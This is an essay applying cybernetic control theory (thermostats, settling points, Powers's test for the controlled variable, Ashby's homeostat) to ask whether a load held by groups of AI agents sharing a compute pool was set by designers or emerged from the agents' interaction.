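# Designed and emergent set points in groups of AI agents that regulate something

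## Set points, feedback and the question of who chose the target

A set point is the value at which a regulating system holds some quantity, as a thermostat holds the temperature of a room. Groups of AI agents can also regulate things, such as a price, a workload or a shared convention. Whoever turns the dial chooses a thermostat's set point, but it may be unclear who chose a group's, particularly when the group holds a value that nobody asked for.

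Suppose an operator tells twenty AI agents that share a pool of computers to keep its load at 60% of capacity, leaving room for urgent work. Each agent has its own work to do and can start jobs, postpone them or move them to another machine. Week after week, the load stays near 65%, a figure that none of their instructions mention. The agents may be trying to meet the operator's target but doing it imprecisely, or they may have arrived at a target of their own. It may also be that nothing is regulating the load and 65% is simply how much work there is.

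The example is made up, but agents do compete for computing resources in this way. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which five agents, producing images, text, video, code and speech, shared a server with a fixed computing budget. Each agent did better work the more computing it obtained, but when their combined demand passed a threshold, the server cut everyone's allocation. *HiveMind* (2026) reports a real run in which 11 copies of the coding agent Claude Code called the same model service at once with no coordination. Three crashed on connection errors. The other eight finished because their requests happened to be spread out in time, and a five-second delay between agents would have allowed all 11 to finish.

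*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), following research on multi-agent systems, defines an agent as a computational process that receives observations from an environment and, under a standing objective, selects actions that affect what the environment does next. This definition covers both a simple pricing algorithm and a language model with access to a computer. A group is two or more agents whose actions affect the same quantity, so each agent changes the conditions the others face. Its members need not communicate or even know of each other. *ToolSched* (2026) points out that an agent running in a container, a sealed-off software environment, is by default unaware of the agents in other containers on the same machine. When a command fails for lack of resources, such an agent may keep retrying, which makes the shortage worse for all of them.

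The designer is whoever builds the agents, which includes choosing or training the model, writing its standing rules and supplying the software around it. The operator is whoever puts the agents to work in a particular place and tells them what to do there. One company can be both, but often the roles are separate, and a designer's choice can then affect the load of a pool whose operator doesn't know about it.

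Sometimes a separate component regulates a group. *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, part of the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many machines, describes an autoscaler that compares average load with a target every 15 seconds and adjusts the number of running copies of a program. It multiplies the current number of copies by the ratio of actual to desired load, so ten copies running at 90% against a target of 60% become fifteen. By default it ignores deviations of up to a tenth of the target, so with a target of 60% it makes no change between 54% and 66%. If an autoscaler like this looked after the pool, the twenty agents would only be the source of the load, and anyone could find the target in the configuration file. The harder case is a group without such a component, where any regulation has to come from the agents' own behaviour.

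### Negative feedback and the thermostat

The temperature of the room is the thermostat's controlled variable, the quantity it keeps near some value. The set point is the value on the dial. A disturbance is an outside influence that would move the temperature if nothing opposed it, such as a cold night, an open window or a roomful of guests. The thermostat turns the heat up when the room is colder than the set point and down when it is warmer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, called this kind of feedback negative because it tends to oppose what the system is already doing. If the same parts were wired so that warmth brought on more heat, they would drive the temperature away from the set point.

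How hard a controller pushes is its gain: the strength of its action for each unit of difference between the controlled variable and the set point. An ordinary thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, so the arithmetic is easier for one that varies the heat in proportion to the difference. Let x be the room temperature, r the set point, g the gain, and d the temperature the room would have with the heating off. If u is the number of degrees that the heating adds, the controller supplies

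u = g(r − x)

and the room ends up at

x = u + d.

The temperature determines the heating and the heating determines the temperature, so the two lines have to hold together. Putting the first into the second gives x = g(r − x) + d, and collecting the terms in x gives

x = (g·r + d)/(1 + g).

This is the steady state, the value at which x rests once r and d have stopped changing. Powers, Abbott and colleagues derive the same result in *Perceptual Control Theory*, with a few more constants, and treat it as the most important equation in their theory of how living things control what they perceive.

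Suppose the dial is at 20°C. The table gives the temperature the room reaches on a mild day, when the room would be at 5°C without heating, and on a cold day, when it would be at −5°C.

| Gain g | Mild day (d = 5) | Cold day (d = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5°C | 7.5°C |
| 4 | 17.0°C | 15.0°C |
| 9 | 18.5°C | 17.5°C |
| 99 | 19.85°C | 19.75°C |

This is because the shortfall, r − x, equals (r − d)/(1 + g), so the larger the gain, the smaller the fraction of the original gap that remains. The effect of the weather is also divided by 1 + g. At a gain of 99, a fall of ten degrees in d cools the room by a tenth of a degree, because the heating makes up the other 9.9 degrees. At a gain of zero, x = d and the dial has no effect.

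Engineers cannot raise the gain without limit. A room takes time to warm, so a very strong controller keeps adding heat after it should have stopped, then overcorrects the other way. Wiener compared the resulting swings to the tremor of a patient with damage to the cerebellum. A moderate gain leaves some error, and *PID Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, explains the usual remedy, called integral action. The controller keeps increasing its correction for as long as any error remains, so it can settle only when the error is zero. Controllers without integral action normally settle a little away from their set points, which is one possible explanation of the extra five points in the computer pool.

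Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply this scheme to a single language-model agent. The text the agent has accumulated so far is the state of the system, the model is the regulator, and the results of the agent's actions, returned as text such as an error message, are the feedback. The model may ignore this feedback and generate its earlier plan again, which Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. In the equation, such an agent has a gain of zero, so it does nothing to bring the load back to 60% even if "keep the load at 60%" is at the top of its instructions.

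### Purpose as correction by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) made prominent the claim that machines of this kind have purposes. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. He also describes the essay as central to the founding of cybernetics.

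Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, which an outside observer can record, and deliberately leave out how the object works inside. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning "a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation" with some other object or event. They use "teleological", an old word for what happens for the sake of an end, to describe purposeful behaviour guided by the error, which is the remaining difference between the object's present state and the goal. They equate teleological behaviour with behaviour under negative feedback.

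Rosenblueth and colleagues classify a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful. They don't classify a clock that way, although somebody made it for a purpose, because its movement doesn't tend toward a final condition. Their definition therefore separates what a thing is for from what it pursues, but it doesn't take into account who chose the target. They call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", although the people who built and launched it decided what it should seek. Two torpedoes that steer in the same way fall into the same class, even if engineers fixed one's target and the other somehow acquired its own.

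Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that a torpedo or a thermostat gets its goal from its maker or user, and that an account based only on behaviour gives no clear grounds for distinguishing such a goal from one that belongs to the system. The criticism is right about the definition Rosenblueth and colleagues gave, but their essay was not trying to draw that distinction. They wanted one analysis that would apply to both machines and organisms, and they got it by ignoring the internal differences between the two.

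The steady-state equation doesn't show where the set point r came from either. It treats r as an independent variable, as it does the weather, and holds whatever the source of r. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes two schools of psychology that use the same control theory but disagree about where r is. Researchers who study pilots and other machine operators place it in the environment, as part of the task. Perceptual control theorists place it inside the person, as what the person wants to perceive. Powers and colleagues add that in an organism a higher control loop sets r for the loop below it, which explains the lower set point but not the higher one. Dubberly's *Cybernetics and Design* (2021) raises the problem directly for the designer's own work: if feedback measures the difference from a goal, "Where does the goal come from? Who sets the goal?"

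### Two questions about the computer pool

Before asking who chose 65%, we need to know whether the agents defend it, because a group can share something without regulating it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents with a daily allowance of credits for calling an outside service, where each agent does best by spending freely. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, each agent had the private aim of keeping its own electricity supply going, with no instruction to preserve the common reserve. The paper describes how such agents can draw the reserve below the level their environment can sustain.

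Ending up in a definite state is also not enough to make a system purposive. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that under the 1943 definition, as Nahas reports the argument, a clock that happened to break down at midnight on the first of January would count as purposive. Marken raises a related objection, using an example from William James. Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo climbs the wall. Marken concludes that a purposive system must not only be directed at a goal but also vary its actions to overcome obstacles. This is a stronger objection to the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour than to the narrower one of teleological behaviour, which already requires correction by error. For the computer pool, a quiet month at 65% is therefore weak evidence, and how the agents respond when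 a large batch of jobs arrives or a few machines fail is much better evidence.

If they do defend 65%, the second question is where the value came from. The real set point may be the operator's 60%, with agents that correct too weakly to reach it. The designer may have trained each agent to leave about a third of any machine free, without thinking of pools. Or each agent may just avoid slow machines and fill idle ones, and these habits may offset each other at 65% load. A defended value is a designed set point if designers or operators imposed it, and an emergent set point if nobody specified it for the group and it results from the members' interaction. The line between the two is not always sharp. The homeostat, a machine that W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, rewired itself until it was stable, and Ashby had not chosen its final wiring.

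An investigator can show that the agents defend a value by disturbing the load and watching the response, but the response might look the same whether the value came from a line in a configuration file or from the habits of twenty agents. To find the source, the investigator also has to know what people specified and what happens to the load when they specify something else.

How an operator can bring the load down to 60% depends on whether the agents are regulating it and, if so, who chose the target. If nothing regulates the load, cancelling some of the work will lower it and it will stay down. If the agents are aiming for the operator's 60% but correcting too weakly, they need to respond more strongly to the error. If they are holding the load at 65% for their own reasons, cancelling work may achieve nothing, because they will bring other jobs forward to replace it.

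## Defending a value and merely coming to rest at one

If an operator cancels a batch of jobs and the pool's load climbs back to 65%, the agents may have kept submitting work at their usual rate until the pool filled up again, without defending that level. Many systems return to their previous state after a disturbance even though nothing regulates them, and a test for regulation has to exclude such systems.

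A marble in a bowl is the usual example of merely coming to rest at a value. After a nudge, it rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom. SERC's *Equilibrium, Stability, Behavior Over Time, Linear Process, and Time Delays* (2006), a science teaching page, uses a ball in a bowl to illustrate stable equilibrium, a state that a system tends to return to or swing around after a slight disturbance.

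*Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) illustrates a settling point with a lake. Rain in the hills feeds the lake, and the deeper the water at the outlet, the faster it flows out. If 100 units of water arrive each day and a tenth of the water above the outlet leaves, the lake settles at 1,000 units, where outflow equals inflow. Adding 200 units once raises the outflow to 120 a day, and the surplus gradually drains away. If the rain increases permanently by a fifth, the lake rises to 1,200 units and stays there.

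The lake's level is a settling point, a value where opposing processes happen to balance, and it shifts when one of those processes changes. Speakman and colleagues point out that nothing regulates the volume of such a lake, although it behaves as if something did. An observer who saw the lake return to its earlier level after one storm, but never watched it through a wetter decade, could easily mistake the settling point for a set point.

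### The dispute over body weight

Physiologists have disagreed for decades about whether body weight is more like the temperature of a heated room or the level of a lake. Speakman and colleagues estimate that an average man of 45 in western Europe takes in only 0.27% more energy over a year than he uses. People who diet or overeat for a while also tend to return to roughly their old weight. According to the set-point model, which Kennedy proposed in 1953, body fat produces a signal, the brain compares the signal with a target, and any difference changes how much the person eats and how much energy the body uses. In 1994 researchers discovered a plausible signal, leptin, a hormone that fat cells release and that acts on the brain.

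The settling-point model explains the same stability without a target. Speakman and colleagues describe a 70 kg person who eats 12 megajoules a day and uses the same amount. If the person cuts intake to 9 megajoules, they lose weight until expenditure also falls to 9, because a smaller body uses less energy. When intake returns to 12, weight rises until expenditure reaches 12 again, at the original 70 kg. The weight recovers because the person resumed the old diet, though someone who saw only the weight might conclude that the body had defended it.

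The models predict different eating after a diet. If weight merely settles, the dieter goes back to eating 12 megajoules and regains the weight slowly. If the body defends a set point, the dieter eats more than 12 until the weight is back. In the Minnesota Experiment, which Keys and colleagues published in 1950, volunteers of normal weight lived on a very low-calorie diet and lost a quarter of their body weight. Their weight levelled off during the diet, as the settling-point model predicts. But when the restriction ended they overate and gained weight fast, which counts against a purely passive balance. A later reanalysis traced the overeating partly to the fat and lean tissue they had lost and partly to their reaction to the restriction itself. Speakman and colleagues also cite evidence against a passive balance that dieters' resting energy use falls further than their weight loss would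 explain.

Other findings count against a fixed set point. People in many countries have grown much heavier since the 1980s, and individuals tend to gain weight after marrying or after moving from Asia to a western country. Defenders of the model can reply that the set point itself moved. Speakman and colleagues answer that a value that changes with marital status or television viewing is not a "set" point. This objection to the word is weak, since a thermostat still has a set point after someone turns the dial. The more serious problem is that if defenders can move the set point to match any weight, they can explain any weight. The explanation is informative only if something other than the weight shows that the set point moved.

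David Wirtshafter and John Davis, who worked on feeding, raised a subtler difficulty in 1977. They argued that a body could have active feedback, in which weight affects eating, and still have no set point. Geary (2018), in *Jack Davis and David Wirtshafter on Settling Points and Parsimony*, puts their model into equations. Let w be the change in an animal's weight, s the strength of a new stimulus to eat, such as tastier food, and h the strength with which added weight suppresses eating. Weight then changes at the rate

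dw/dt = g(s − h·w),

where g determines how quickly the imbalance turns into weight, and it comes to rest at w = s/h. Doubling the stimulus doubles the gain in weight, and doubling h halves it. No term in the model stands for a target weight. As Geary explains, a set point is an input to a system, whereas a settling point is an output.

The difference is hard to see from outside, because g(s − h·w) equals gh(s/h − w). Like the thermostat's rule, this multiplies a constant by the difference between a fixed value, s/h, and the current one, the weight w. An animal built this way would overeat after a fast, because a low weight suppresses eating less than a high weight does. The overeating in the Minnesota Experiment is therefore evidence against the passive, lake-like version of the settling-point model, but not against Wirtshafter and Davis's version. Geary complains that the later debate often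 misdescribes how settling-point control works.

Changing the stimulus while leaving the supposed target alone gives better evidence. Rats with damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus, a part of the brain involved in appetite, grow heavy and appear to defend their higher weight, but on sufficiently unpalatable food they maintain the same weight as normal rats. Wirtshafter and Davis could explain this by a smaller s, while the set-point model does not readily explain it. They preferred their own model because it was simpler, and held that only the discovery of a set point in the brain would justify assuming one. Four decades later, Geary judged that the data still did not settle the matter. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, a 2018 review, also found no consensus. One model it lists, the dual intervention point model, combines both ideas by proposing that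 the body defends an upper and a lower limit and that weight drifts between them.

The operator of the computer pool should therefore watch both the load and the rate at which agents submit work. If agents submit at their usual rate after a cancellation, they are refilling the pool without responding to the load, as rain refills a lake. If they submit faster than usual until the load is back and then slow down, the load is affecting what they do. The operator should also test both lasting and one-time changes, and both large and small disturbances. Agents that defend only an upper limit will ignore a small batch of jobs, much as the Kubernetes autoscaler ignores small deviations from its target.

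### Powers's test for the controlled variable

In *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (1994), William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, defined control in a way that excludes the lake. A system controls a variable if it acts on the variable to keep it in an arbitrary state despite other unpredictable influences of comparable size. "Arbitrary" here means that the outside forces that would normally determine the state no longer do.

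Powers illustrates the difference with a seesaw that has a heavy child on one end and a light child on the other. Left alone, it rests with the heavy child on the ground, which is an equilibrium like the marble's. If a bystander pushes down on the light child's end to hold the board level, the forces balance again, but the bystander now determines the resting position and could choose a slant instead. The energy for the push comes from the bystander's food, and the board's only link back to the bystander is sight. The balancing should therefore stop if the bystander's eyes close, whereas the marble has no comparable link to cut.

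The test for the controlled variable turns this definition into a procedure. An investigator guesses which quantity a system controls, disturbs that quantity, and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the quantity moves about that far, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, and the investigator can trace the difference to the system's own actions, the system controls that quantity or something closely tied to it.

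Suppose the operator adds enough jobs to raise the pool's load by 20 points, from 65% to 85%, and the load rises only to 67%. The agents have cancelled

(20 − 2)/20 = 0.9,

or 90% of the disturbance. In the steady-state equation a disturbance moves the controlled variable by 1/(1 + g) of its full effect, so 2 = 20/(1 + g) and the gain is 9. In Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, volunteers used a stick to control a bar of light on a screen. Their gain was typically at least 30, enough to cancel about 97% of a disturbance.

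Knowing the gain helps test one explanation of the extra five points, that the agents aim at the operator's 60% but correct too weakly. If their correction is proportional to the error, then x = 65, r = 60 and g = 9 give d = 110, which means that without the agents' restraint, their jobs would have to demand 110% of the pool's capacity. If the operator finds that the demand would have been only 85%, the agents are defending a value nearer 63% than 60%.

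The result depends on how the investigator arrived at the figure of 20 points. The operator could measure it by running the extra jobs alongside a replay of the agents' recorded work, because a replay does not postpone jobs in response to added load. The missing 18 points must also be accounted for by jobs that the agents delayed or moved to other machines. If those jobs are instead waiting in a queue managed by the pool's own software, that software offset the extra load, rather than the agents.

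The lake does not defend its level, because the water rises exactly as far as ordinary physics predicts. Outflow grows with depth, so a lasting increase of 20 units in the daily rain should raise the water by 200 units, and it does. The lake would seem to cancel almost all of the rise only if the prediction carelessly held the outflow at 100 units a day, since the water would then be expected to rise without limit. The marble does not defend its position either, because a steady push moves it up the side exactly as far as you would predict from its weight and the slope.

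Crowding can have a similar effect in the pool. Agents that wait for one job to finish before starting the next will submit less work when the machines are busy, because each job takes longer. The replay has to reproduce this slowing, or the operator will credit the agents with regulation they are not doing. The operator can also check by giving the agents a false reading. If the real load is 65% and their monitoring tool displays 80%, agents that use the tool to regulate the load will cut back and the real load will fall, while agents that are only waiting for slow jobs will carry on as before.

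Observers can also easily guess the wrong quantity. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, showed people a video of two hands moving pens in the opposite loops of a knotted rubber band. The person on the left had instructions to keep the knot over a dot, and the viewers had to work out what those instructions were. None of the 102 viewers in the first study succeeded, and in an online study only 13% of those new to the demonstration did. Many thought the person was drawing something, such as two boxing kangaroos. Asking viewers to watch the knot made almost no difference.

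Willett and colleagues then simulated a controller whose only goal was to keep the knot at a set position, and its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. The simulation fitted best when that position was 32 pixels to one side of the dot and 10 pixels off vertically. The person saw the board at an angle, which made the knot look centred when it was not. The person therefore defended a different value from the one in the instructions, despite following them. Agents told to hold a load of 60% might likewise hold 65% if their monitoring tool reads five points too low.

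### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) contains an older criterion, directive correlation, which concerns the match between a response and the circumstances it has to meet. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, took up Sommerhoff's scheme two decades later. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, describe it with five sets of events:

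- D, the disturbances;
- S, the events in the system that needs regulating;
- R, the events in the regulator;
- Z, all the outcomes that may occur;
- G, the good outcomes within Z.

Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. D includes the angle at which the bird appears, the wind and the light, and S covers the movements of bird and gun. R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and G is the set of outcomes in which the shot hits. R is a good regulator if its response to every disturbance in D combines with the events in S to produce a hit. Sommerhoff also required that the disturbance change both the circumstances and the response, and that a response suited to one disturbance fail under another, so a fixed aim that happened to hit every bird would not count.

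Let G be the range of pool loads from 63% to 67%. On Monday a large batch of jobs arrives, and the agents postpone some of their own work. On Tuesday several long jobs end early, and the agents bring work forward. Each response keeps the load in G that day but would have driven it out of G on the other day, so the agents meet the criterion.

Agents could be defending a value for their load even if the load never moved. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that responds to an error from regulation that responds to the cause of the disturbance. A centre in a cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools, but the cow's skin also detects cold air directly, so the cow can respond before its blood cools. If icy air blows past the animal, its temperature rises without falling first. Agents that can see a queue of incoming jobs could likewise make room for them before the load changes.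 An investigator who looked only for error correction, as Rosenblueth and colleagues did in 1943, might find no errors and conclude that nothing was regulating the load.

The lake does not satisfy the scheme under lasting changes in rainfall, because its level moves out of any narrow band. Single disturbances are a harder case. Let D be a nudge to the marble, S the marble's displacement, and R the pull of the slope. Every displacement is met by a pull toward the bottom of the bowl, a pull in the other direction would not bring the marble back, and the marble always ends up at the bottom. The marble therefore satisfies the scheme, as does a lake after a storm, unless there is some reason to deny that the pull of a slope is a response.

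### Nagel's criteria and the marble

According to Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher Ernest Nagel regarded goal-directedness as a property that a system has because of how its parts are organised. Such a system has plasticity, meaning it can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes. It also has persistence, meaning it keeps to the goal despite disturbances because internal changes compensate for them. Nagel's example is the human body, which keeps the water content of blood at about 90%.

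The marble seems to have both plasticity and persistence. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl, along many paths, and returns there after a nudge. A pendulum returns to its lowest point in much the same way. If these two properties were sufficient for goal-directedness, any stable system would qualify, and "goal-directed" would mean little more than "stable".

Nagel replied by adding a requirement, taken from Sommerhoff, that he called orthogonality. The disturbed quantity and the quantity that compensates for it must be able to vary independently, so that the known laws of nature do not tie each value of one to a single value of the other. The marble fails this requirement because its position in the bowl determines the pull toward the bottom. The water content of the blood does not determine kidney activity in this way, since a drug or a disease can separate the two. Their match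 in a healthy person therefore depends on how the body is organised.

The lake also fails the test, because the depth at the outlet determines the outflow. If someone fits a gate to the outlet and hires a keeper to open it whenever the water passes a mark, the lake and keeper together pass, because the gate could be open or shut at any given depth. The agents pass too, if they respond to what their tools report about the load. No law of physics makes them postpone a job at a load of 70%, and a programmer could make the same agents start more jobs instead. The false reading shows directly that the real load does not determine their response, because the response changes while the real load is still 65%.

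Okasha calls the independence requirement "somewhat obscure", and it is difficult to apply. Once the parts of a regulator are in place, its response may follow from the disturbance as strictly as the pull on the marble follows from the marble's position. The response is independent only in that it would differ if the parts were connected differently. But the pull on the marble would also differ in a bowl of another shape, so applying the requirement involves deciding which changes to allow.

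Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the laws known at the time. In a 1961 book, Nagel had already left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis. He noted that before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. This looseness matters little for the pool if the investigator states what stays fixed. If the machines and their scheduling software stay constant, the question of whether the agents' responses can vary separately from the load is definite.

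### The good-regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby used Sommerhoff's scheme to prove the result in their title, now known as the good-regulator theorem. If a good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, one might hope to find the target in the model. The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns regulators that make outcomes vary as little as possible, with variation measured by entropy:

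H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if only one outcome ever occurs, and larger when the probability is spread more evenly over several outcomes. According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators gives exactly one response to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this function from states to responses.

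To prove this, suppose that in one state of the system a regulator's response sometimes leads to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. The regulator could lower the entropy by shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common, so it is not optimal. In any one state, all of an optimal regulator's responses must therefore lead to the same outcome, and discarding all but one of them makes the regulator simpler without changing the outcome.

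Conant and Ashby take as given the possible responses, states and outcomes, the rule by which responses and states produce outcomes, and the goal. Entropy depends on how often outcomes occur, not on which outcomes they are, so a group that always kept the load at 65% would get a perfect score of zero, as would one that always kept it at 60% or 95%. In Sommerhoff's version, someone has to specify G before anyone can tell whether R is a good regulator. Neither version explains where the agents' 65% came from.

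More detailed records of the agents' responses may not help. Powers showed in 1978 that a system with high gain produces almost exactly the output needed to cancel the disturbance, so the relation between the two reflects the environment and reveals little about the system's interior. For example, a bird whose eyes cannot move in its head turns its head to follow a bug, and the angle of its head matches the angle of the bug precisely, even if its nerves and muscles respond unevenly. Similarly, if the agents cancel nearly every disturbance, the work they hold back will match the work that arrives, however they are built and even if none of them represents a target load.

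Powers held that users set the set points of machines and that organisms set their own, a distinction he based on the kind of system. The disturbance test gives the same result for both, so a measured gain of 9 shows that the agents defend the load but not whether anyone chose the value they hold it at.

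## What Ashby's self-rewiring machine shows about the source of a target

The homeostat doesn't fit neatly into Powers's division between machines and organisms, because Ashby built it but the machine set many of its own internal connections. Ashby, a psychiatrist, used it to test an idea about how brains learn.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes a kitten that comes near a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, spit at it or walk almost into it. Later it learns to sit where the fire warms it neither too much nor too little. An animal has too few genes to specify every nerve connection behind such behaviour, so Ashby looked for a mechanism that could find the right connections by itself.

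Ashby called his solution an ultrastable system. Some of its internal settings stay constant until a certain condition arises, then jump to a new value, as a fuse blows at a certain current. Ashby tied these jumps to the essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits if the system is to survive or count as working. While they do, the settings hold and the system behaves in one regular way. If that behaviour carries an essential variable past a limit, a setting jumps and the system behaves differently. This repeats until the system's behaviour keeps the essential variables within their limits. Each new attempt has no tendency to be better than the last, and the system never compares them.

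### Four magnets and 390,625 combinations

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire attached to the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the voltage it picks up depends on the magnet's direction. The unit converts this voltage into a current that is zero when the magnet is centered and grows as the magnet turns away. Each unit sends its current to the other three and back to itself. The currents push on the magnets through coils, so moving any one magnet can disturb all of them.

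Two settings on each connection between units determine which way the current pushes and how much gets through. With some combinations of settings, when the operator pushes one magnet aside, the others move in response and bring all four back to the centre. With other combinations, the movements reinforce each other and the magnets swing further and further out.

Ashby could adjust the connections by hand, but he also gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions, each of which gives the connections different values. He took these values from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together have 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a unit's magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, its current becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the unit's switch keeps stepping to the next position until the relay opens. Once the magnets return towards the centre, the switches stop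 and the connections stay as they are.

The simplest demonstration used one unit connected to itself. If x is the magnet's angle from the centre and a is the value of the connection, then, ignoring the magnet's momentum,

dx/dt = a·x.

When a is negative, the magnet returns to the centre, and when a is positive, it moves away faster and faster. Ashby reversed the connection by hand, which changed the sign of a, and the magnet moved past 45 degrees. The switch moved once and happened to land on a value that brought the magnet back. He reversed the connection again, and the switch went through three unsuitable values before the fourth worked.

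Ashby also connected two units. He set the connection from the first to the second by hand and let a switch control the connection back. When he reversed the hand-set connection, the switch eventually reversed the other one, which cancelled his change.

### A miswired autopilot and a glass fibre

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aeroplane level. When the plane rolls to the right, the pilot has to move the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot makes every small roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trip the relays, and the switches would step until they reached connections that levelled the plane. From then on it would correct rolls normally.

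The method works only if the plane survives the search. Ashby admitted that it is useless when disaster comes without warning. For example, if a particular position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them off centre, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position.

In both machines, a person decided that the plane should fly level, but the homeostat's designer does not need to know how the ailerons work. Ashby estimated that making an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable would require someone to adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly, whereas an ultrastable system would need only about six items specified, however many variables it had. These items include which variables are essential and where to set the limits that trigger a change.

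Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had thought of only after building it. In one test, he started with three units that were already stable and joined the front two magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable. The switches stepped to new connections, and when Ashby pushed a magnet aside, the machine corrected the displacement. When he then gently removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the new connections kept it stable only with the fibre in place.

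No one could have predicted those connections from Ashby's plans for the machine, because the plans didn't include the fibre. An investigator would have had to know what was attached to the machine while it was searching. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a paper on computer memories that must cope with change, describes how ultrastable systems keep the configuration they have found even after the disturbance that set off the search has gone. This is why lifting the fibre caused trouble. Similarly, agents that worked out how to share a computer pool while a quarter of the machines were out of service might keep sharing it that way after the machines came back, and that arrangement might then work badly.

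### What Ashby fixed and what the machine found

Ashby fixed the centre, the limit of about 45 degrees, the values on the switches, and the rule that a switch moves only while its magnet is past the limit. The machine found a combination of switch values that would keep the magnets inside the limit, given how it was connected and what was attached to it.

The search could not have moved the centre. In the equation for a single magnet, x = 0 makes dx/dt zero whatever the value of a, and the same is true of four magnets, because each pushes on the others only when it is off its own centre. Stepping the switches therefore changes whether the magnets return to the centre, and how strongly, but not where they return to. If somebody presses on a single magnet with a steady force f, the equation becomes

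dx/dt = a·x + f,

and the magnet comes to rest at x = −f/a. A connection of −4 lets it move a quarter as far as a connection of −1. In the thermostat's terms, the machine finds its gain, including whether it pushes the right way, and Ashby supplied the set point. The homeostat is good evidence that a machine can arrive at its own means of regulation, but it is no evidence that a machine can arrive at its own target.

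The connections the machine ends with can still be predicted. The angles of the four magnets and the positions of the four switches together determine what happens next, so anyone who knew all eight, and the values on the switches, could work out the result. Ashby remarked that an observer who could see only the main variables, here the magnets, would see the machine change its behaviour for no apparent reason. Similarly, even if the operator of the computer pool could have predicted 65% from a careful enough simulation, this would not by itself mean that the operator had chosen it.

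### Limits without a fixed resting place

Ashby's general principle is less restrictive than his machine. He illustrated it with a point moving inside a boundary, where every contact with the boundary changes the pattern of movement. The first two patterns carry the point to the boundary. The third has a stable resting place, but the point starts where the movement is outward, so it reaches the boundary again. Under the fourth, the point moves to a resting place inside the boundary and stays there. The principle does not require that place to be the middle. Wang and colleagues write the corresponding requirement for AI agents as x(t) ∈ Ω at all times, where Ω is the region in which the system remains viable. Every point inside Ω meets this requirement equally well.

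A small change to the single-magnet equation gives a machine of this more general kind. Let the switch supply two random values, a and b, so that

dx/dt = a·x + b.

If a is negative, the magnet comes to rest at −b/a, and the switch stops if that point is within the limits. One run might end with the magnet at 10 degrees and another with it at −30, and in each case the magnet would return to its new resting place after a push. This machine can settle at any point that keeps its essential variables within their limits. The real homeostat is the special case in which b is always zero.

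Suppose the operator of the computer pool gives up the 60% target and tells the twenty agents only to keep the load between 40% and 80%. If nobody held any work back, their jobs would demand 110% of capacity. The agents hold work back once the load passes some level c, by h points for every point above it. This is the thermostat's rule again, with c as the set point and h as the gain, so the load x comes to rest at

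x = (110 + h·c)/(1 + h).

Whenever the load goes outside the operator's limits, the agents change c and h more or less at random. The table shows five combinations they might try, and what happens to the load if new jobs then add 20 points of demand.

| Level c | Strength h | Resting load | Load with 20 points of extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 92.5% | Already outside the limits |
| 30% | 9 | 38% | Already outside the limits |
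| 45% | 4 | 58% | 62% |
| 70% | 9 | 74% | 76% |
| 40% | 1 | 75% | 85% |

Agents that tried these in order would stop at the third and keep the load near 58%. If they had tried the fourth first, they would have kept it near 74% under the same instruction. The operator specified a range, and the value within it depended on chance and the agents' habits. Populations of language-model agents can likewise reach different conventions from different random starts.

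The last combination in the table looks almost as good as the fourth until the extra jobs arrive. The load then rises to 85%, which starts the search again. Disturbances therefore remove arrangements that correct too weakly. With a strength of 1, a 20-point change in demand moves the load by 10 points, so an arrangement can survive such changes in both directions only if the load normally rests between 50% and 70%. With a strength of 9, the load moves by 2 points and can rest anywhere from 42% to 78%. After a few busy months, the operator is likely to find a group that either strongly corrects changes in load or keeps the load near the middle of the range, though the instruction asked for neither. An investigator who found the load steady at 60% could easily conclude that somebody had asked for 60%.

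### Whether such a system has to settle

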